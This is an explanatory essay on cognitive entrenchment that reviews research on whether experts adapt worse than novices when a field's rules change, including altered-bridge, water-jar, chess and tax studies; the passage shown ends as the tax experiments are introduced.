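# Cognitive entrenchment: how experts fare when the deep rules of their field change

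## What it means for the deep rules of a field to change

Cognitive entrenchment is a high level of stability in an expert's knowledge of a field. The concern is that this stability makes people slow to adapt when the field changes. For example, an American tax practitioner may have spent twenty years claiming the standard deduction, a fixed sum that taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing any expenses. If Congress disallowed it, the practitioner would have to break a habit that long ago stopped feeling like a decision, while a student who learned of the deduction last month would have almost no habit to break.

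Experts may suffer more from the change than beginners. Psychologists and accounting researchers tested versions of that claim between 1989 and 1993, using an altered form of bridge and problems in tax law. In the tax experiments of Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (*Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, 1991), a well-practised rule hindered the more experienced practitioners. Dane later named the condition cognitive entrenchment in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010). Researchers still disagree about how far the claim holds, and much of the disagreement is over who counts as an expert, what sort of change is at issue, and how to measure whether experts suffer more.

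### Enough bridge to follow the examples

Card games make good examples because someone can change a single rule, leave the rest alone and observe the effect. In bridge, four people play in two partnerships, each holding thirteen cards from an ordinary pack of four suits (spades, hearts, diamonds and clubs). They play in rounds called tricks. One player leads by putting down the first card, and the others follow in turn with a card of the same suit if they have one. The highest card of that suit takes the trick, unless somebody who has run out of the suit plays a trump, a card from a suit that outranks the other three for that deal. Whoever takes the trick leads to the next one.

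Before play begins, the players hold an auction, called the bidding, in which each side offers to take a certain number of tricks with a certain suit as trumps. Bids count only the tricks beyond six, so a bid of four hearts is a promise to take ten tricks with hearts as trumps. The side that bids highest must take the tricks it promised, and the other side tries to stop it. One member of the bidding side, the declarer, plays both of that side's hands, and the opponent on the declarer's left plays the first card, the opening lead. Partners may not tell each other what cards they hold, so they use their bids and leads to convey that information.

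Who has the lead matters a great deal in bridge. In a deal from a bridge column in the Press Herald, South is playing a four-heart contract, wins the first trick with the ace of clubs, and then leads the ten of hearts, which East takes with the ace. East sees little chance of beating the contract by ordinary means and leads the three of diamonds, hoping South will think it is East's only diamond and misplay the hand. East can try this only because winning the trick gave East the lead.

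### Expertise and schemas

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, follow the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson in defining expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on the tasks of that domain. Requiring reproducible performance rules out luck. A beginner with good cards can beat a champion on one deal, so tournament organisers have many tables play the same deals, and the expert is the player who consistently gets more out of the same cards. The definition also excludes people who have only a reputation for expertise. An astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without predicting anything, and Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than psychology students. This matters for entrenchment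 because a rule change can't take away an advantage from someone who never performed better than a novice.

Experts differ from novices mainly in having a schema, an organised body of knowledge about a field, including how its parts relate. Larrick and Feiler illustrate this with a well-known passage that describes a procedure in vague terms (arrange things into groups, don't do too many at once, repeat the whole cycle later). Most people who read it without context remember little. People who are told beforehand that it is about doing the laundry remember it well, because they already have a schema for laundry and can fit each sentence into it. In the deal above, a bridge player's schema similarly connects the ace to the trick it will win, the trick to the lead that follows, and the lead to what South will conclude from a small diamond.

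The National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a classic chess experiment in which a master, a good club player and a novice each looked at a middle-game position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. On the first attempt, the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the novice 4. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, all three placed two or three correctly. The master's advantage came from knowing how pieces relate to one another in real games, so it disappeared when the pieces no longer had those relations.

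### Surface change and deep change

A schema can survive some changes and not others. Suppose a bridge club prints new cards on which the suits are stars, moons, cups and keys, but keeps every rule. This is a surface change, which alters names or appearance but not the relations that determine which actions work. Now suppose the club keeps its old cards but rules that whoever plays the *lowest* card to a trick leads to the next. This is a deep change, because it alters those relations. East's ace of hearts still takes the trick but no longer earns East the lead, and the diamond ruse no longer works. High cards used to win both the trick and the lead. Now they win only the trick, so a player has to rethink almost every decision about when to play them.

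A rough way to tell a surface change from a deep one is to write a dictionary from the old game to the new one, with "star" for "spade" and so on. If every good play in the old game translates into a good play in the new one, the change is on the surface. The more good plays that become bad ones, the deeper the change.

One reason experts and novices should react differently to change is that they attend to different things. The National Academies' chapter describes a study in which physicists and students sorted mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The physicists grouped the problems by principle, such as conservation of energy, while the students grouped them by the objects in them, such as inclined planes. A change in the objects ought therefore to upset the students more than a change in the principles, which they might barely notice. The reverse ought to be true of the physicists.

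This is only a tendency. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 study in which doctors diagnosed skin complaints from a photograph, a list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Everything on the list was true, though some of it had no bearing on the diagnosis. Trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterward. The relation between symptoms and diseases had not changed, only how the doctors received the information. The more experienced doctors' skill evidently included a way of looking as well as knowledge of which symptoms go with which diseases.

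### A larger drop and a reversal

A larger drop for experts is different from a reversal, in which they fall behind novices they used to beat. In an invented example, a bridge expert and a novice take the same test, marked out of 100, before and after a deep change. If the expert falls from 90 to 70 and the novice from 50 to 45, the expert has the larger drop but is still 25 points ahead. If the expert falls to 40 instead, the result is a reversal, with the expert 5 points behind the novice.

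Every reversal involves a larger drop for the expert, who started ahead and must lose more than the novice to end up behind. But an expert can lose more and still stay ahead. A reversal happens only if the expert's extra loss exceeds the original lead, which is 40 points in this example. People who write about the rigidity of experts often confuse the two claims, though evidence for one is much weaker evidence for the other. According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), deep changes in the altered-bridge experiment gave experts more trouble than novices, but the experts still outperformed the novices.

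The two outcomes also need different explanations. Suppose 20 of the expert's 90 points came from knowledge that held only under the old rule. When the rule changes, the expert loses those points and falls to 70, without having been rigid at all. The novice had little such knowledge and so loses little. We should therefore expect that even a perfectly flexible expert falls further than the novice, at least on the first day. But knowledge that has merely become useless cannot push the expert *below* the novice. At worst it leaves the two level, assuming they are alike in other respects such as general ability and effort. A reversal requires the old knowledge to do harm, by prompting plays that are now bad or by hiding plays that are now good. Psychologists call this negative transfer.

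A larger drop may also include some harm. Two scores, one from before the change and one from after, are not enough to tell how much of the 20 points came from knowledge that no longer applies and how much from interference. A flexible expert should relearn at least as fast as the novice learns, so continuing to make the old plays after many deals under the new rule is better evidence of entrenchment than one bad afternoon.

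Whether an expert's drop is "larger" than a novice's also depends on how it is measured. If the expert falls from 90 to 70 and the novice from 30 to 20, the expert has lost twice as many points, but the novice has lost a larger share of the starting score (33 per cent against 22). The problem is worse on tests where people can guess. If blind guessing earns 25, a novice who starts at 30 has only about five points to lose, so almost any expert will appear to suffer more. A reversal, in which the novice ends up ahead of the expert, avoids this problem because changing the scale cannot change who is ahead, provided higher scores stay higher. This is a reason to take reversals more seriously, and to be wary of a larger drop among experts when the novices started too low to fall much.

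### A replaced rule, a better way to play, a new field

The rules of a field can change in quite different ways. In the simplest case, an authority replaces a rule, as when Congress disallows a tax deduction or a bridge club changes who leads. The old practice becomes wrong on a particular date, which somebody usually announces. The announcement may matter a good deal. Larrick and Feiler report a 2002 study by Wood and Lynch in which consumers who already knew a lot about a type of product learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue marked the information as new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned it better than the others.

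Announcing a rule change does not always change practice, even among people whose job is to apply the rules. Tokson (2015), in *Judicial Resistance and Legal Change*, argues that American judges often go on applying law that a higher court has overturned. He attributes this partly to habit. A judge hearing a 500th slip-and-fall case applies the familiar doctrine without deliberating afresh, and may revert to it after it has been overturned. Tokson also points to the time and effort that a new rule requires, and to judges' attachment to doctrines they have spent years justifying in writing. He finds resistance especially common where a simple rule gives way to a standard that takes more work to apply. A judge might therefore understand the new rule perfectly well and still apply the old one. That would be a failure to comply, so persistence with an old rule should not be counted as a failure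 to adapt unless the judge's motive is known.

In other cases the rules stay the same, but people discover that the best way to play under them is different from what everyone had thought. In bridge, for example, expert advice has changed on which card to lead first in a suit your partner has bid, though no change in the rules of bridge prompted this. According to Sports Illustrated's *The art of leading misleadingly* (1964), the advice began, in the older game of whist, with the highest card of the suit. It moved to the fourth best, then to a low card from three headed by an honour (one of the top cards), and then to a low card from any three. Under that last convention, a partner who sees a high card can infer that the leader holds no more than two cards in the suit. Some experts still objected in 1964 that showing an honour mattered more than showing the number of cards.

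Baseball went through something similar. Larrick and Feiler observe that professional teams overvalued players' speed, relative to patience and power in hitting, until statistical analysis showed otherwise. The conventional experts had been mistaken all along, and the old way never really stopped working. A card player who keeps leading the highest card likewise does about as well as ever against the same opponents (unless the partner has switched conventions and misreads the card), and falls behind only as other people improve. So there may be a widening gap but no drop to measure, and the expert gets little feedback that anything is wrong.

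Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, discuss the football manager José Mourinho. He had won more than 25 titles, but journalists had begun to write that rivals with newer methods had left him behind. This is weak evidence, since it comes from pundits and a manager's results also depend on players and money, but it illustrates what people usually mean when they say a game has moved on.

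The remaining kind of change is a person's move to another field, in which the rules of both fields stay the same. Larrick and Feiler list among the main findings on expertise that superior performance in one domain transfers very little to others; being able to escape checkmate does not help anyone detect fraud. Some things do carry over. The National Academies' chapter describes a study in which two historians, only one of them a specialist on Abraham Lincoln, interpreted documents about Lincoln's views on slavery. The non-specialist began about as badly as a group of future schoolteachers, explaining away contradictions in the documents with modern ideas like press conferences and spin doctors. Then he began to suspect that the problem was his ignorance of the nineteenth century, and he worked his way to roughly where the Lincoln specialist had started. The future teachers kept their first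 interpretations. The non-specialist lacked a schema for the subject, but he could still use his historical method, including the habit of noticing when he did not understand.

It can be hard to tell whether replacing a rule changes a field or creates a new one. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with changed rules is a new game, in which the bridge expert is not an expert. If so, experts' larger drop in performance at altered bridge is no more evidence of rigidity than a grandmaster's trouble with fraud detection.

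Cognitive entrenchment matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems ask experts to judge what the systems produce. A mathematician grades a proof, or a physician grades an answer about a drug, and developers can then train the system to produce more of what the expert approved. If the expert marks down a correct solution because it is unconventional, training can spread the mistake well beyond that one answer. The situation looks most like the discovery of a better way to play a game, since the mathematics and the patients are the same as before, except that the expert only has to recognise the better play, not find it. That might make the task easier when the expert can check a solution step by step, or harder when the expert's schema is itself the standard for a good solution. Experts still have reason to be suspicious of strange answers, because many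 of them are wrong.

People's confidence in their own judgments is of only limited help in sorting these cases. Larrick and Feiler cite a study that asked information technology specialists and undergraduates questions about information technology. Each person answered with ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. The specialists' estimates were more accurate and their ranges were narrower, but both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

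## Before 1989: theories of skill that predicted rigid experts and flexible ones

The first clear demonstration that practice can keep people from seeing a better method came from arithmetic puzzles. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a monograph on problems in which a person must measure a given amount of water using three jars of known size. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of them. In the second, jar A holds 21 quarts, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves the next four problems, which use different numbers.

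In the seventh problem, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 quarts and the target is 20. The recipe still works, but filling A and pouring off C is quicker. Psychologists call a problem with both a long and a short solution a critical problem. In the ninth, called the extinction problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target is 25. The recipe now leaves 42 quarts, and only the short method (28 − 3) works.

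According to Bilalić and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of people who had worked through the practice problems missed the short method on the critical ones, and 64 per cent failed the extinction problem, compared with 5 per cent of a control group that skipped the practice. Luchins used the German word Einstellung for the pull of a familiar method that keeps a person from seeing a better one. English-speaking psychologists also call it a mental set.

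In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalls that one of his examiners thought the differences between the groups were impossibly big. The thesis adviser challenged the examiner to pick any class and watch Luchins run the experiment there. Most of the students used the long method, and the examiner, though amazed, still insisted that something must be wrong. By then Luchins was well on the way to testing thousands of people of all ages. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) reports that one group of college freshmen used the long method in 77 per cent of their solutions to the first two critical problems. But when Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

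A critical problem resembles the discovery of a better way to play a game, since the old method still works and solvers aren't prompted to look for another. The extinction problem is closer to a changed rule, because the old method now gives a wrong answer. On that problem the practised group did worse than the unpractised one. But, as Bilalić and colleagues point out, nobody becomes an expert by solving five puzzles, so the result shows only that practice can do this kind of harm.

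### How much practice it takes

Experts have had far more practice than five puzzles, so it matters whether the effect grows with practice. Luchins thought that the number of practice problems made no difference after the first, but offered no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009), Crooks and McNeil randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems. The table gives the percentage of students in each group who succeeded.

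| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

Most students missed the short method after a single practice problem, but many failed the extinction problem only after 20 or 40. People therefore seem to stop looking for a better method after very little practice, and to have trouble abandoning a failed method only after much more. None of the students failed the extinction problem after five or ten practice problems, whereas 64 per cent of Luchins's practised group did. Crooks and McNeil's groups were small, about 13 students each, and the students who solved 40 problems may have been tired or bored. They doubt that fatigue explains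 much, because the session was at most half an hour longer and these students were solving the puzzles faster at the end than at the beginning.

People who used the long recipe on a critical problem may also not have been making a mistake. Shulman remarked in 1951 that someone who already has the recipe can finish a critical problem in seconds, and would probably need longer to stop, look and discover the short cut. Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, built a mathematical model of this idea and fitted it to data reconstructed from Luchins's thesis. In the model, people prefer solutions with few physical steps, avoid mental effort, and learn what sort of problems they tend to meet. The model reproduced all of Luchins's main effects, but not when Binz and Schulz removed any one of the three principles. This defence of the long recipe is more convincing for the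 critical problems than for the extinction problem, where a person who sticks to it gets the wrong amount of water.

### What knowledge costs when nothing has changed

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, explained a chess master's memory for real positions by chunks, groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as a unit. If short-term memory has room for only about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be packing four or five of them into each. Randomly arranged boards contain few familiar groups, so chunking can explain why the master lost the advantage on them without knowledge having done any harm. But the master did worst of the three players on random boards. Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, suspected that the master had tried to place the pieces according to rules and strategies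 that the random boards violated.

That conclusion rests on only one master, who saw just two random middle-game boards. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 comparisons of strong and weak players on random boards. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in every comparison except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo (a rating of playing strength), compared with about five on real positions. Scrambling the pieces therefore reduces experts' recall much more than novices', but experts don't fall behind.

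Arkes and Freedman found better evidence of harm in their own experiments, which involved no change of rules. They had 32 undergraduates read four short baseball stories, take a 45-question baseball quiz, and then rate how sure they were that each sentence on a list had appeared in a story. The 16 students with the best quiz scores averaged 37 correct answers, and the other 16 averaged about 3. The knowledgeable students were better at telling a true sentence from a false one when the two differed in a plain fact, such as whether a player had moved to second base or third, but worse when the false one replaced "sacrifice" with "bunt", which means nearly the same thing to a baseball fan.

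The most instructive sentence concerned a play in which the fielding side tried to put out two runners at once. The story mentioned that the runner from third base had scored, so anyone who knows baseball can infer that the attempt failed and a runner was safe at first, which the story did not mention. Students rated sentences from 1 (certain it had been in the story) to 7 (certain it had not). The knowledgeable students gave this inference 2.6 on average and the others gave it 3.8. Another story tested the reverse because of a mistake in preparing the materials. Its false sentence had the manager send in a right-handed pitcher where fans would expect a left-hander, and the knowledgeable students were more confident in rejecting it. A second experiment compared Ohio University students with Oregon students on stories set around the Ohio campus. The Ohio students again did better on plain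 facts and worse on sentences they could infer from local knowledge.

These experiments show actual reversals, but Arkes and Freedman designed the sentences to produce them. The students' inferences were correct, and only a test of exact wording would count them as errors. The same habit could do more damage in a field whose rules have changed, because an expert who fills in what normally follows may "remember" the old pattern in a case that broke it. Arkes and Freedman also suggest that experts who mistake their inferences for observations will believe they have more evidence for a diagnosis than they do.

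### How practice could make an expert rigid

Psychologists developed several theories of automatization, the process by which practised actions become fast, effortless and no longer deliberately controlled. The three most influential, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, disagree about what practice changes, but all imply that a practised person may have trouble when the rules change.

In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider distinguished controlled processing, which is slow and takes effort, from automatic processing, which is fast, takes little effort and is hard to control deliberately. Processing becomes automatic when the same thing repeatedly calls for the same response, though later work suggested that practice need only be mostly consistent. A new bridge player, for example, has to think about who will lead after an ace takes a trick. After thousands of deals in which the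 winner of the trick leads next, seeing the ace brings to mind a plan for that lead. If the club then changes who leads, the ace looks the same and still brings the old plan to mind. To stop it, the player must pay attention to a step that practice has made automatic.

John Anderson's 1983 theory, whose later versions are called ACT-R, describes skill as a collection of productions, which are rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". A learner begins with facts and general instructions and gradually converts them into productions. Practice then compiles these, merging several small steps into one larger rule, and strengthens the ones that give good results. In the jar puzzles, a beginner might fill B, check what is left, pour off A, check again, and pour off C twice. After compilation, the learner may have a single rule, which is to compute B − A − 2C whenever given three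 jars and a target. This rule skips the intermediate checks, which were chances to notice that A − C already gives the answer. After so many successes, the rule is also stronger than any new rule, which starts out weak.

Gordon Logan's instance theory, from 1988, explains automatization by memory alone. A novice works out each answer by some slow general method and stores the case with its answer. When a similar case comes up, the general method and all the stored cases race, and the fastest supplies the answer. The more cases are stored, the more likely it is that one of them is very fast. If each had a 1 per cent chance of coming to mind within half a second, the chance that at least one did would be about 10 per cent with 10 stored cases and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000. After a change of rule the expert stores new cases as well, but if old and new cases are equally quick, 10 new ones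 among 1,000 old ones will supply the answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

The theories make different predictions about which changes will hurt experts. If experts rely on stored cases, they should suffer most when new cases look like the old ones. An unfamiliar appearance might even protect them, because it would bring fewer old answers to mind. A bridge club that redesigned its cards when it changed the lead rule might then see less rigidity than one that changed only the rule. If the rigidity comes from compiled rules about tricks and leads, redesigned cards would probably offer less protection.

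Some psychologists have drawn the opposite conclusion from automatization. They argue that once a method takes no effort, a person has attention to spare to consider whether it still fits, so rigidity should rise with practice and then fall. Crooks and McNeil cite a study in which babies searching for a hidden toy showed this pattern within about a dozen trials. The students Crooks and McNeil tested did not become less rigid after up to 40 puzzles, though 40 may have been too few for such a complicated method.

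### Why chunking theory predicts flexible experts

Chase and Simon's idea of chunks developed into a theory that predicts flexible experts. A beginner has few, crude chunks, so many different chess positions look alike. With experience, a player learns to distinguish positions more finely and connects each pattern with moves that suit it. An expert should therefore notice sooner when a position is unusual, and have more alternatives when the usual move won't work. Bilalić and colleagues, who tested chess masters in 2008, infer from this theory that the more expertise people have, the harder it should be to lock them into a stereotyped response.

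The same argument applies to the altered bridge game in which the lowest card earns the next lead. A novice may know little more than that high cards win tricks. An expert already knows how to control the lead without winning, by losing a trick on purpose so that a particular player leads next. The expert therefore has to rethink when to use a method that the novice still has to invent.

Research on how chess players choose moves partly supports the theory. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) had 48 Swiss players think aloud while choosing a move in one position. The masters considered an average of 3.2 different first moves, compared with 6.5 for strong club players, the third of four skill groups, and they chose better moves. The masters apparently recognised promising moves instead of searching for them. This is efficient while the rules stay the same, but after a deep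 change, a player who considers only three moves could easily overlook the one that the new rule has made best.

Whether experts become rigid may depend on how varied their practice was. Shulman describes the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 distinction between two kinds of mental map that an animal might form of a maze. A strip map contains one path to the goal, while a comprehensive map also covers the surrounding area. Both lead to the same behaviour until the maze changes, and then only the animal with the comprehensive map can find a new route. In Shulman's own experiment, ten rats learned a short path to food, and Shulman then used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. Once free of the harness, the rats tended to keep taking the zigzag path even though the short one was still open.

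People solving Luchins's puzzles likewise practised a single method. Chess players meet a great variety of positions, which gives them a reason to learn fine distinctions, while a tax practitioner whose clients are all alike may have mostly repeated one method. If so, the theories of automatization and of chunking could each be right about different experts, or about different parts of one expert's work.

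### How long should an old rule survive?

None of these theories specifies exactly how many cases it should take to abandon a rule that has stopped working. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on what the learner assumes. Suppose a cue, such as a symptom, has meant A in 900 of an expert's 1,000 cases and B in the other 100. A novice has seen 10 cases, 9 of A and 1 of B. Then the rule changes, and the cue always means B.

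Suppose that both people average all the cases they have seen. After 800 new cases the expert's record stands at 900 As and 900 Bs, and B looks more likely after the 801st. The novice's record is level after 8 new cases and favours B after the 9th. The expert needs 89 times as many cases only because the expert's record is longer. Someone who relied on stored cases in the way Logan described, and recalled them all equally quickly, would be just as slow.

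Suppose another learner allows a 1 per cent chance, when the new cases begin, that the rule has changed. For this learner, B has a 10 per cent chance under the old rule and a 90 per cent chance under a new one, so by Bayes' rule each B multiplies the odds of a change by nine. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 9 to 99 after one B, 81 to 99 after two and 729 to 99 after three, which are probabilities of about 8, 45 and 88 per cent. After three surprising cases, the learner concludes that the rule has probably changed and expects B next time.

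The expert's 1,000 cases help this learner notice the change sooner. They are good evidence that B used to turn up one time in ten, so three in a row are surprising. A novice with ten cases can't be sure of that figure, and B may always have been more common than it seemed. If both start by treating every possible rate of B under the old rule as equally likely, and otherwise reason as before, three Bs leave the expert about 88 per cent sure of a change and the novice only about 40 per cent sure. The novice needs a fourth B to think a change more likely than not.

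So the averaging expert is rigid because they assume the field is stable, and not because of the amount they know alone. If the rule never changes, averaging is the right method. A learner who allows for change will occasionally raise a false alarm, since three Bs in a row turn up by chance about once in 1,000 cases under the old rule, but the As that follow soon correct the mistake. The exact chance of a change that the learner assumes at the start makes only a modest difference. A learner who puts it at 1 in 10,000 needs five Bs instead of three, and only one who puts it at zero will never be convinced.

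Unlike the example, which concerns a person's beliefs, theories of automatization concern behavior. An expert can be certain that the rule has changed, perhaps because Congress announced it, and still begin the old response before thinking. A tax practitioner can learn of the change by reading the new law, without seeing any surprising cases, but may need many repetitions to replace the old habit.

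Some indirect evidence suggests that expectations about the field affect rigidity. Binz and Schulz's model reproduced Luchins's results only with the assumption that people learn which problems they are likely to meet. Someone who has just seen five B − A − 2C problems has a reason to expect a sixth. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that people also keep using one way of representing a problem to avoid the mental effort of switching to another. An expert with a moderate suspicion that the rules have changed might therefore wait for more evidence before switching.

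How easily people switch strategies also depends on the kind of change. According to *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, even young children switch well when someone tells them to, or when feedback shows that their strategy no longer works. Knowing whether to switch is harder when the current strategy still works but a better one may exist. The suspicious learner in the example recovers quickly only because every new case contradicts the old rule. Someone solving a critical jar problem gets the right amount of water every time, so the results never contradict the old method.

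## 1989 to 1993: altered bridge and a changed tax rule

Luchins's students practised a method for a few minutes before it stopped working. At the end of the 1980s, two groups of researchers ran similar tests on people with years of practice. The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer. Garry Marchant and three other accounting researchers gave tax problems to students and practitioners who had just read a case that limited a familiar rule.

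In the bridge study, the experts stayed ahead of the novices even after the rules changed. In the tax study, the practitioners fell behind the students only in using a case they had just read, and only when the researchers tried to help them use it. Later writers often mistakenly merge the two studies into a single finding that experts do worse than novices when the rules change.

### Playing a changed game against a computer

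Using a computer as the opponent makes it easier to see how a new rule affects a player's skill. If four people played an altered game, all of them would be confused at once, and an expert's outdated plan might succeed against an equally outdated defence. A program has no habits to break and follows the new rule from the first deal. It also plays the same way against everyone, so a novice doesn't gain by meeting weaker opponents. But part of an expert's skill at a real table is reading other people, and that skill is less useful against a program.

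Frensch and Sternberg made both surface and deep changes to bridge. In the best-known deep change, whoever played the lowest card in a trick, rather than the winner, led the next one.

### Three tricks from the end

A single trick shows why this rule should bother an expert more than a novice. Suppose South is the declarer in a deal without trumps, and each player has three cards left. South leads next, followed by West, North and East.

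| Player | Spades | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| South (declarer) | ace, queen | 5 |
| West | king, 7 | jack |
| North (South's partner) | 4, 3 | 8 |
| East | 6, 5 | 9 |

The ace of spades will win a trick whenever South plays it. The queen can lose to West's king, because West plays after South whenever South leads. South would much rather have West lead a spade, since South would then play last, after seeing West's card.

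An expert therefore leads the 5 of diamonds, intending to lose the trick. West wins with the jack and must then lead a spade, having no other suit left. If West leads the 7, South wins with the queen and then the ace. If West leads the king, South wins with the ace and then the queen. Either way South takes two of the three tricks. Bridge players call this an endplay. In *Expert Thinking*, Stewart describes it as putting a defender on lead when any card the defender plays will lose one or more tricks.

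Under the altered rule, South leads the 5 of diamonds and West wins with the jack as before. But South's 5 is the lowest card, so South has to lead again, from the ace and queen of spades. If South plays the ace, West keeps the king and later captures the queen with it. If South plays the queen, West takes it at once, and the ace wins the last trick. South ends up with one trick instead of two. To make West lead, South would need a trick on which West plays the lowest card, and no such trick is left.

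A novice who has never heard of an endplay might start with the ace of spades. That wins one of the three tricks under either rule. The altered rule cuts the expert's total from two tricks to one, so the two finish level, even though the expert has not been stubborn.

The old plan can also do harm. Declarers sometimes give up a trick they could have won because the endplay will win them two later. An expert who did that from habit under the altered rule would lose the trick without winning the later two, and would finish behind the novice.

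The new rule also affects the auction. Bridge players value a hand before the play by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An ace is worth that much partly because it wins both the trick and the next lead. If the lowest card earns the lead, an ace loses some value and a 2 gains some. An expert who has bid by this count for decades would have to replace it, while a novice may barely have learned it.

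### What happened to the players

*Nature of creativity* (Sternberg, 2006) summarised the bridge results while setting out a theory of creativity in which creative people "buy low and sell high" with ideas, taking up ones that are unknown or out of favour. Knowledge helps them because they need to know where a field stands to move it forward, but it can also leave them with a closed and entrenched view. Sternberg used the bridge study as an example of this entrenchment. Under the ordinary rules the experts played better than the novices. A surface change hurt both groups slightly, and both recovered quickly. A deep change initially hurt the experts more than the novices, but the experts recovered later.

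Bilalić and colleagues add that the perceptual changes gave novices more trouble than experts. This is compatible with Sternberg's summary, in which both groups suffered slightly, and is what one would expect if novices attend more to appearances. The deep change caused a larger drop for experts than for novices, but the larger drop was temporary, and experts kept their lead in the altered game, as Bilalić and colleagues report from Frensch and Sternberg's 1991 chapter on the work.

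The drop has two competing explanations. Sternberg's is that experts make more and deeper use of the game's structure, so they have more to rethink when it changes, as South did in the example. Bilalić and colleagues report, with some scepticism, another explanation, that automatization made it hard for the experts to produce or use new procedures. Overall scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but counting the old endplays that experts still attempted in each deal would help.

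The experts' recovery makes a strong version of the automatization account less likely. Bridge also offers good conditions for recovery. Bilalić and colleagues note that harm from earlier learning is often easy to spot and correct, because performance suffers. South leads the 5 of diamonds, expects West to lead next, and finds within seconds that it is South's turn again.

The experts' continued lead is not surprising, because most of bridge stays the same when the rule for who leads next changes. Players still have to follow suit, remember which cards have gone, and work out who holds the missing king. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, cite an experiment in which practice on one word processor reduced the work of learning a second one by 60 to 90 per cent, depending on how similar the programs were. Similarly, a bridge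 expert learning the altered game has to relearn one important thing but can reuse much of what they already know.

Surface changes also hurt experts a little, and more recent work suggests a reason. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025) compared the memory of 52 Chinese bridge experts, each with more than 10,000 hours of training, with that of 55 people who knew playing cards but not bridge. Everyone saw hands of thirteen cards in four columns, with either one suit per column or the suits mixed. The experts' advantage depended on the suits being sorted, but not on whether the cards within a column ran from high to low.

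A second experiment separated the familiar look of a hand from the abstract rules behind its arrangement. The familiar look helped experts recognise hands they had seen, and both the look and the rules helped them recall hands. These experiments tested memory rather than play, but they make it plausible that some bridge skill is tied to the appearance of the cards, and that new-looking cards would put an expert at some disadvantage until they became familiar.

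### What the summaries of the bridge study leave out

Sternberg and Bilalić and colleagues both summarise the study without giving the number of players, how good the experts were, how the computer scored the players, or how many deals they needed to recover. These gaps matter most for the claim that the experts' play dropped more than the novices', which would mean little if the novices had started too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the experts stayed ahead.

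The experiments also have an awkward publishing history, which may explain why later accounts differ. *On Being an Expert* (Sternberg and Frensch, 1992), a chapter on the costs and benefits of expertise, refers readers to the pair's then-unpublished 1989 manuscript on expertise and flexibility. Psychologists who wanted the details had to find them in edited books or rely on other people's brief summaries.

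Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, summarizes Frensch and Sternberg's study in one sentence, saying that expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to a version of the game with a changed bidding procedure. This is at best a partial description, because it leaves out the lead and the contrast between surface and deep changes. The two descriptions could still be compatible, since Frensch and Sternberg altered the game in more than one way, and a change to the suits or the lead could affect the bidding. A bid of one spade outranks a bid of one heart because the suits have a fixed order in the auction, so reordering the suits reorders the bids. Whether a change to the bidding is deep depends on what it does, since renaming the bids would be a surface change, while changing which bids outrank others would be a deeper one.

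Wiley's placement of the study is a bigger problem. The sentence appears in a review headed "When Nonexperts Outperform Experts", among studies in which, Wiley writes, novices can outperform experts because the task runs counter to highly practised behaviour. Wiley says only that the experts in this study had a harder time adapting, but a reader who goes by the heading will think the novices outperformed them.

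The evidence supports the claim that experts lost more than novices only when the change was deep. Some retellings extend this to any change, but Sternberg's summary doesn't support that, and the finding that perceptual changes gave novices more trouble contradicts it.

### A tax rule and a case that limited it

The tax experiments tested whether people would use a precedent. Lawyers and accountants often settle a new problem by applying the reasoning from a similar earlier case, which psychologists call analogical transfer. Marchant and colleagues compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Each person read a decided case and then worked on a new problem.

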